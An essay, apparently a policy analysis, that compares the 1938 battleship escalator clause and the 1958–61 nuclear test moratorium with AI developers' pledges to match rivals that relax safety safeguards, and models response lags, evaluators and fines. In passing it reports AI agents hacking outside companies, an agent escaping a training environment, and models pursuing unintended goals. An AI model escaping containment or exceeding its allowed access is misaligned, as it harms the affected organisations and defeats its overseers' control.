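Japan laid down Yamato on 4 November 1937, to a design of 64,000 tons with nine 18.1-inch guns. By January 1938, newspapers were reporting that Japan planned three battleships of 46,000 tons (for example, *A BIGGER NAVY*, Papers Past). That month the US attaché asked his foreign colleagues about the ships and reported their consensus that the ships were well over 35,000 tons, although he himself doubted it (Pyke 2016, *Blinded by the Rising Sun?*).

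According to Hansard (1938), the record of the British Parliament, the three governments asked Japan on 5 February for explicit assurances that the reports were false, and warned that they would otherwise resume their freedom to build. Japan refused a week later. According to a press report archived by Papers Past, Japan called the request unfair because it implied that Japan was violating treaties it had not signed.

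Japan's refusal was suspicious, but Article 25 required a ship, or at least a decision to build one. Johnson reported from a meeting in London on 1 March that France had been unable to establish with certainty that Japan was building one (*The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*). A week later, Hull conceded that the United States had "no completely convincing evidence" either (*The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, 1938). He wanted to escalate anyway, because Japan's silence itself affected US security.

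Some US officials were uneasy about this. *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)* records that Norman Davis preferred Article 26, a general clause on changed circumstances, because the United States could not certify what Japan had done. But Article 26 would have let the signatories change only that year's building programmes, not the size limit.

To save time, British officials suggested giving notice at once and holding any talks with Japan during the three-month wait. By 1 April, when Yamato had been under construction for five months, Britain and the United States had decided to invoke the clause. France would do so only if another European power exceeded 35,000 tons, according to Papers Past's *NAVY STRENGTH*. The same report says Japanese naval circles regretted the American decision and warned that Japan would have to build bigger ships if the Americans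 did.

On 30 June 1938 the three powers raised the limit to 45,000 tons. According to Hansard, the first lord of the Admiralty told Parliament that Britain had wanted a lower figure and would stay at 40,000 tons for now. The new limit came less than eight months after Japan laid down Yamato, which is fairly quick for three governments. They acted that quickly by accepting Japan's refusal to answer in place of the proof that Article 25 seemed to demand. OpenAI's clause would not easily allow that shortcut, because it requires the company to "rigorously confirm" a change.

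### Knowing that a rival has moved, but not how far

The new limit was close to what most of the attachés had guessed, but 19,000 tons below the real ship's design. According to Pyke, the Japanese navy hid the difference by leaving the usual details out of its published budget and swearing workers to secrecy at the Nagasaki yard, which was building Yamato's sister ship. A British attaché who saw welding lights through the yard's screens in January 1939 estimated that the hull was over 720 feet long, when it was 839. A navy spokesman also said that the navy had no ships of 40,000 or 45,000 tons under construction, which was true because the new ones were much bigger.

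Papers Past's *ARMS RACE* reports that in May 1939 the US chief of naval operations told Congress that the Japanese ships were believed to displace 42,000 or 46,000 tons. In February 1944 an American aircraft photographed one of them. According to NavWeaps, experts correctly concluded from the photograph that the ship carried 18-inch guns and displaced at least 60,000 tons, but then argued that such a ship would be impractical. In December 1944, US naval intelligence still listed Yamato at 45,000 tons with 16-inch guns.

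A country that acted on poor information to save time could also start a race where there had been none. American intelligence received reports it considered reliable of large Japanese cruisers of about 17,000 tons. Pyke writes that the United States ordered six Alaska-class cruisers to counter them, though Japan had never designed such a ship. When Japanese intelligence learned of the Alaska class, the naval staff ordered six large cruisers in response, but Japan never started building them.

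### Five years to build a reply

The raised limit allowed the signatories to build bigger ships, but construction took years. The United States laid down Iowa, its first 45,000-ton battleship, on 27 June 1940 and commissioned it on 22 February 1943, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Iowa III (BB-61)*. Britain laid down two 40,000-ton ships in 1939 and never finished them.

Iowa's construction began almost 32 months after Yamato's, but Iowa entered service only 14 months after Yamato because the United States built it in 32 months, while Japan took over 49 to build Yamato. A responder with more shipyards and steel can thus recover much of a late start, as a faster AI developer could. The United States had still not fully caught up, because Iowa was considerably smaller and had smaller guns.

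The early move brought Japan no lasting advantage. Yamato and its sister ship Musashi spent the decisive years of the war mostly idle, and American aircraft sank both. The United States had planned a class of battleships that could have fought them on equal terms, but it kept diverting the steel to aircraft carriers and cancelled the class in July 1943. Japan's lead was in a weapon that was losing importance. Pyke notes that the American misjudgment would have mattered far more if Japan had used the ships more effectively, so the outcome is weak evidence of what a similar lead in carriers would have been worth.

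### The nuclear test moratorium

The moratorium on nuclear tests was much less formal than the naval treaty, with no inspections and no required period of notice. The United States and Britain offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October 1958, when talks on a permanent ban began in Geneva, provided that the Soviet Union stopped too. The Soviet Union tested on 1 and 3 November. President Eisenhower said that this released the United States from its offer, but that the country would not resume testing for the time being. The Soviet Union then stopped, and none of the three tested again for almost three years. If Eisenhower had matched the Soviet tests immediately, the moratorium would have ended in its first week.

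On 28 August 1959 the Soviet government pledged not to resume nuclear testing unless the Western powers did so first. At the end of that year Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, but promised to give notice beforehand. France had promised nothing, and it tested its first bomb in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. The Soviet Union argued that tests by a member of NATO helped the whole alliance, and cited the French tests when it announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume. Anthropic's commitment about competitors with strong safety measures has the same weakness, because it depends on all of them and a single exception could undo it.

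The first Soviet test took place on 1 September 1961. More than 40 followed in about two months, including one of roughly 50 megatons, the largest man-made explosion ever. The physicist Andrei Sakharov later recalled that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had told weapons scientists on 10 July that tests would resume that autumn. Soviet laboratories therefore had at least seven weeks to prepare while their American counterparts still expected the moratorium to continue.

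On 3 September President Kennedy and the British prime minister proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, but the Soviet Union kept testing, and on 5 September Kennedy ordered American underground tests to resume. The first took place in Nevada on 15 September, so the United States had formally matched the Soviet resumption within two weeks. But that test yielded less than three kilotons, and the United States learned less from it than the Soviet Union was learning from its own tests.

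Atmospheric tests took far longer to match. Kennedy was reluctant to add to radioactive fallout, and the United States had to negotiate with Britain to use Christmas Island as a Pacific test site. He announced preparations on 2 November 1961 and ordered the tests on 2 March 1962. The first took place on 25 April, more than five months after the Soviet series had ended.

Both sides kept their results secret, so it is harder than in the naval case to judge whether the Soviet Union gained a lasting advantage. Kennedy said in March 1962 that the Soviet tests had brought substantial gains in weapons design. He worried most about further Soviet tests without Western progress in between, which could have widened a Soviet lead during the response lag. The United States prevented this by holding about three dozen tests in the Pacific by November 1962. When the two countries agreed in 1963 to stop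 atmospheric tests, the clearest Soviet lead was in bombs of tens of megatons, for which American planners saw little use.

### Kennedy's lesson and the readiness policy

In his address of 2 March 1962, Kennedy said that the United States had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He also rejected another moratorium during which the United States would stay ready to test, an option the government had examined and found impossible to carry out. He argued that top scientists would not keep preparing an experiment that might never happen, and that large laboratories could not stay alert while waiting for another country to break its word.

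A year and a half later, Kennedy's administration adopted a readiness policy after all. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and let any party withdraw on three months' notice. To win Senate support, he accepted safeguards the military chiefs had asked for. The United States would continue testing underground, maintain strong weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and improve its ability to detect violations. The country kept Johnston Atoll in the Pacific available as a test base until 1993, when Congress stopped funding it.

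This largely answered Kennedy's own objection, because underground tests gave the scientists real work to do. A complete ban would have left them waiting, as the moratorium had. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ever tested in the atmosphere again, but it is hard to tell how much readiness contributed to this. Atmospheric tests are easy to detect, the public hated the fallout, and both countries could learn most of what they wanted underground.

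### How far the comparison with AI developers holds

The table divides each response into the time to detect the first move, decide on a reply and catch up.

| | Battleships | Underground tests | Atmospheric tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move | 4 November 1937 | 1 September 1961 | 1 September 1961 |
| Detect | 3 months until the formal challenge, though the true size was still in doubt in 1944 | No delay | No delay |
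| Decide | Nearly 5 months | 4 days | 6 months |
| Catch up | 2 years until construction began, then 32 months to build | 10 days until the first test | 8 weeks until the first test |
| Total | 5 years and 4 months | 2 weeks | Nearly 8 months |

Kennedy could order underground tests at a site the United States already had, and they caused little fallout. Atmospheric tests required a new base and a decision he disliked. Similarly, an AI developer could switch off a filter faster than it could start a postponed training run. It might also take longer to relax a safeguard whose removal frightens its own staff than one few people care about.

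Both first movers prepared in secret, and an AI developer could do so at least as easily. Japan could hide the size of a battleship but not that it was building something enormous, and no country could hide an atmospheric test. A large data centre is also visible, but outsiders cannot see whether a developer is monitoring the models it trains there, and a missing safeguard leaves nothing like fallout to measure. Detection could therefore be the longest stage of the response to an AI developer, though it was the shortest stage of the American response to the Soviet tests.

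Naval technology also changed slowly enough to make a late response tolerable. Under the London treaty, a battleship became over-age only after 26 years, so Iowa's 14-month delay was less than 5% of a ship's expected life. Because Yamato took four years to build, the other powers had years to react before Japan could use it. By contrast, a new AI model may be ready five months after training starts, and in autumn 2026 a record on Epoch AI's capability index stood for no more than ten weeks. A 14-month delay between AI developers would span several generations of models.

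States also have motives and means that companies lack. Japan's navy was preparing for a possible war, and the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin, so both had reasons to accept a race, and a company worried about its profits might not share them. Governments could pay for years of catching up with taxes, whereas a company that falls behind may lose the revenue it needs to respond. But a company can hire a rival's researchers, while no navy could hire the designers of Yamato. AI developers also answer to governments that can inspect them all and require the same safeguards of each, a power nobody had over Japan or the Soviet Union.

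## Ways to shorten the delay or reduce the gain

A promise to match would deter better if the response lag, L, were shorter or the lasting lead, A, were smaller. A government can also punish developers for weakening their safeguards, so that deterrence no longer depends on rivals. Between July and November 2026, AI developers, their employees and the White House proposed measures of all three kinds, but almost none are binding.

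### The proposals and whom they bind

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of companies that build frontier models, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever became necessary. They did not call for an immediate slowdown. Axios reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 29 July that he had discussed the "need" to slow development with White House officials.

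In September, Amodei proposed three steps. Each developer would admit outside evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary.

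Amodei followed in November with an outline for a federal law. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

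| Proposal | What it asks for | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier", July | Tools for slowing AI development if necessary | Nobody |
| Amodei's first essay, September | Embedded evaluators, then agreed limits on pace | Anthropic, by its own promise, and only as regards evaluators |
| White House accord, September | Internal controls, outside evaluators, board oversight | Six companies, morally but not legally |
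| Amodei's second essay, November | A federal law with five elements | Nobody unless Congress acts, though Anthropic has begun to follow parts of it |
| OpenAI's proposal, November | Shared limits, with proof of safeguards at each threshold | Nobody until developers agree |

The binding rules are in state laws such as California's SB 53, which mainly require disclosure. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), from the lawmakers behind three such laws, calls recent incidents in which AI agents hacked real companies a "warning shot".

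### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outsider with ongoing access much like an employee's. In Amodei's plan, evaluators check that a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both how it trains its models and the finished products. Amodei writes that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. OpenAI started admitting outside assessors that month.

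Suppose a rival secretly starts a training run that it had promised to delay. The model comes out after five months, and the responder then needs a month to confirm what happened, a month to decide, and a month to start its own run, which therefore begins eight months after the rival's. Now suppose evaluators at the rival report every month on whether it has kept to its published safeguards. The responder gets its confirmation within a month and can start its own run within three months instead of eight.

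The table shows what the first mover gets at an effective discount rate of 0.5. Restraint would give it 3. The lasting lead either grows with the lag (A = 4L) or is a fixed jump.

| Response | Lasting lead | First mover's weighted yearly average |
|---|---|---|
| After eight months | A = 4L, which comes to 2.7 | 4.0 |
| After three months | A = 4L, which comes to 1 | 2.4 |
| After three months | Fixed at 2 | 3.2 |

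If the lead grows with the lag, the evaluators restore deterrence. The faster response also makes restraint risk-dominant, with an expected payoff of 1.9 against 1.7 for relaxing when the rival is equally likely to do either, as long as the first mover's lead does not reduce the responder's payoff. But if relaxing brings a fixed lead of 2 or more, no response is fast enough to deter it, and the evaluators would only let the responder learn sooner that it had fallen behind. Such a lead could arise if the first mover gained ten points of market share and never lost them, or if its secret run produced a model that permanently sped up its research.

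The example also assumes that evaluators are allowed to tell rivals what they find, and Anthropic's redactions of METR's findings suggest that companies would resist this. But a rival only needs to know whether a safeguard is still in place, and a monthly yes or no would reveal few trade secrets. If the monthly answers stopped, rivals would have to decide whether to assume the safeguard had been relaxed.

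Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Those supervisors work for an authority that can penalise the bank, whereas AI evaluators are there because the company let them in, and a company that made the promise unilaterally can withdraw it. Amodei seems aware of this, since he wants governments to require other frontier developers to match Anthropic's commitment.

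Evaluators might matter most for Anthropic's promise to hold back, which requires strong evidence about competitors. If every relevant developer gave them access, the evaluators could supply that evidence and so bring the promise into effect.

### Measuring everyone on the same scale

A responder also has to establish how capable a rival's model is. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* that Amodei's call to slow the pace of AI did not specify how to measure that pace. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed using perplexity, another form of the pretraining loss, to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. OpenAI adopted the idea in its proposal eight days later.

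Regular figures that included unreleased models could speed up detection as well as confirmation. If a rival's loss suddenly fell while it was supposed to be waiting, others would have reason to suspect a secret training run. But a developer that hid a training run would presumably hide its results too, so others would need some reason to trust the figures, such as checks by evaluators.

O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objects that loss depends on the test data and on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.8 per token, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 0.95. The second model predicted the passage better, because its total loss is 190 and the first model's is 200, even though its average is higher. Developers could avoid both problems by dividing the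 total loss by the number of characters and testing every model on the same hidden text.

O'Shei's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that loss does not closely track what a model can do with tools or how dangerous it is. A developer at an agreed limit on loss could keep improving its models through later training, as OpenAI did between GPT-4o and o3. A limit on computing power would not work well either. Judging by Anthropic's December paper on measuring capabilities, a limit of 10^26 operations would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing, but thought it much better than computing power alone because much of the acceleration seems to come from using that power more efficiently.

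O'Shei would instead test models in isolated environments to see whether they complete tasks and respect limits on their access. OpenAI does not intend to rely on perplexity alone either. According to Constantin, it wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

However, measures of capability do not show whether a safeguard is in place, and sharing them could make a leader speed up, as in some models of patent races. The shared figures are most useful alongside evaluators' reports on safeguards.

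### Incident reports and a readier response

OpenAI is developing a framework for reporting serious cases in which its models pursue unintended goals, including during internal use. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writes that the company also supports a legal duty to warn other organisations promptly when a model breaks through their security and accesses or damages protected systems. Such a duty would help victims learn of an attack sooner.

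A duty to report the relaxation itself would help competitors more. If developers had to give a month's notice before lowering a safeguard, as the naval powers of the 1930s had to before exceeding their limits, a rival could use that month to prepare its response. A developer that meant to cheat would not give notice, but it would then be breaking a clear rule as well as a vague expectation.

The responder can shorten the rest of the delay itself. In the example with monthly statements, it spent two of the three months deciding and starting its run. It could agree in advance on what evidence would justify a response, assess the added risk, and keep a training run ready to start. If that halved the time it spent on these steps, the total delay would fall from three months to two. This might matter in a short contest. At r = 2 and A = 4L, the longest tolerable lag is about 2.7 months, so a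 response after three months narrowly fails to deter, but one after two months succeeds.

Readiness costs money, since chips reserved for an emergency bring in no revenue. A developer could use them for safety research in the meantime, much as underground tests kept American weapons scientists busy under the 1963 readiness policy. But a rival that discovered a fully prepared training run might reasonably conclude that the developer was about to relax its safeguards first. However well OpenAI had prepared, it would still have to confirm what the rival had done.

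### Limiting how far anyone can get ahead

Where the lead itself is the problem, developers could agree to limit it. OpenAI has already written, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, that it might at some point be important for the most advanced projects to limit how fast they increase the computing power used for new models. The law that Amodei outlined in November includes a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successive generations of AI by themselves. Lehane writes that such self-improvement is not happening today and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe.

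If a speed limit halved the rate at which the lead grows, from A = 4L to A = 2L, the longest tolerable lag at r = 0.5 would rise from about 5 months to 7.6. A response after seven months would then deter, but one after eight would narrowly fail. This assumes that the first mover obeys the speed limit while breaking its other promises. A developer willing to train in secret without proper safeguards may be just as willing to train too fast, so the speed limit reduces the lead only if somebody can verify compliance.

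A limit on the rate of progress also tends to preserve the existing ranking, because a follower that isn't allowed to improve faster than the leader can't catch up. The follower therefore benefits less from joint restraint. If its benefit is 2 a year instead of 3, the longest response lag at which it can still be deterred falls from 17 months to 7, even without any lasting lead. The same limit could therefore make the leader easier to deter but the follower harder to deter.

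A common threshold is better for the follower, because the leader has to stop there until it can show that its safeguards are sufficient. How much the threshold narrows the lead depends on how freely developers share their safety research. Suppose the leader reaches the threshold seven months before the follower and needs six months to build adequate safeguards. If the follower also needs six months, it stays seven months behind. If the leader publishes its methods and the follower needs only two months, the gap shrinks to three.

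Developers could also share the winnings. In the earlier contest for a prize worth 100, relaxing first was worth 56 if the rival never responded, and restraint was worth 47.5. If the winner has to give the loser 30, restraint is still worth 47.5, but relaxing first is worth only 46.4, so restraint is better even if the rival would never respond. Sharing also reduces the fear of being left behind. A developer whose rival has relaxed gains 16 by matching it immediately if the winner takes everything, but only 6.4 if the winner gives up 30.

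A payment from the winner to the losers is attractive in theory but may be hard to enforce, because the winner might by then be extremely powerful. A developer might also invest less in safety, or in anything else, if it expected a large payment for losing. Neither Amodei's five elements nor OpenAI's two principles include such a payment.

### Competition law and the interests of incumbents

Agreed limits have a legal problem that unilateral promises largely avoid. US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and a court might treat an agreement to improve products more slowly as the same kind of restriction, even if its purpose was safety. Exchanging detailed information about progress could also attract suspicion, because cartels are easier to sustain when rivals are well informed about each other. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination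 are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Without that support, developers may have to rely on separate promises, and matching would remain slow and uncertain.

Governments have reason to be cautious about giving that support. Companies at the frontier are proposing many of the rules, and they would benefit from any that slowed newcomers. OpenAI acknowledges part of the danger. Lehane wants safety requirements to apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories and warns against "entrenching incumbents". Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman has also warned against concentrating AI power in a few hands.

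Exempting smaller developers addresses the complaint about burdens on startups, but an exempt developer could then approach the frontier with weaker safeguards. The large developers would have to decide whether that released them from their own restraint. Tying the rules to a model's capabilities, as Lehane suggests, would reduce this risk if regulators could tell in time that a small developer's model had crossed the threshold.

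The argument for the rules may be right even though the companies making it stand to benefit. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, "at a real competitive cost". A company that has accepted such a disadvantage has reason to want its rivals to accept it too, to protect its position and to make another pause feasible. Outsiders can judge the resulting rules without knowing anyone's motives, by checking whether a newcomer with good safeguards could meet them.

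### Penalties that do not depend on rivals

A developer that matches a rival's weaker safeguards punishes the rival but also adds to the danger. A legal penalty can deter without doing so, and it can be used even when no other developer could remove the rival's lead.

In the example with a three-month response and a fixed lead of 2, the first mover gained slightly by relaxing its safeguards. A fine of about two months of a developer's payoff under joint restraint, imposed at the three-month mark, would cancel that gain. For a company whose payoff under joint restraint was $10 billion a year, the fine would be about $1.8 billion, far above SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. If the first mover had only a 50% chance of being caught, the fine would have to be twice as large.

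The fine would have to be much larger if it replaced matching. Suppose rivals did nothing and a regulator made the first mover restore its safeguards after three months, but let it keep its lead. The first mover would still earn 2 a year more than before, and deterring it would take a fine worth about 18 months of its payoff under restraint. A smaller fine would be enough if the regulator also reduced the lead, for example by banning the company from using the model it had trained without safeguards.

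Existing federal proposals stop well short of this. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its June blueprint for a federal law, would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, evaluate the most capable models. But OpenAI wants the center to recommend mitigations and "not … approve or block deployments", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. By September, Lehane was asking governments to set shared standards for when development should slow or stop, which suggests OpenAI had come to accept stronger rules.

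The two companies have also differed over state laws. In June, OpenAI wanted federal law to override state laws on the same frontier risks, although it supports state laws until Congress acts. Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him and shares his view that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Lawsuits alone would do little to deter a company from relaxing its safeguards first, since they usually come years after the harm, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

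Until such a law exists, the White House accord leaves most of the policing to the companies. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes it as a continuation of self-regulation, focused on independent audits and "robust internal controls". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers it in many ways a positive step but thinks questions remain. Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start".

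Basu recounts a New York Times report, published on the day the accord was signed, that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Internal controls are of limited use if the people they are meant to restrain can overrule them. The accord's outside evaluators and independent board oversight could help if the evaluators and boards learn of such warnings and can act on them.

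Amodei hopes that reputation will push developers toward safer practices. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. If bad publicity and lost recruits reduced a developer's payoff by 1 a year while it alone had relaxed its safeguards, T would fall from 5 to 4, and without a lasting lead the longest tolerable lag at r = 0.5 would rise from 17 months to 26. A relaxation that nobody hears about would not have this effect. Mowshowitz objects more broadly that Anthropic, in trying to lead on safety, is also racing to build superintelligence, which makes others race faster, and that even its best practices are far from adequate.

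### Developers beyond the reach of an agreement

All six signatories of the White House accord are American. A US law could also cover foreign developers that sell there, but it could hardly control how a Chinese company trains a model in China. If American developers halved their pace and Chinese developers kept theirs, a seven-month gap would close in 14 months. By then, American developers would have gained only seven months for safety work, compared with the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

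That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Chinese developers copy some of what the leaders do and would have less to copy if the leaders slowed down. Amodei also wants to maintain export controls on chips, and Mowshowitz reports that he backs three bills to restrain China further. Stricter controls could preserve more of the American lead and so allow a longer slowdown. They might also make the Chinese government less willing to join an agreement on pace, which Amodei treats as a separate and harder step.

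Amodei welcomes the incident hotline that the White House agreed to set up with China in September, which is a small step towards coordination. The hotline could spread news of an accident quickly, but it would not reveal that a developer had dropped a safeguard.
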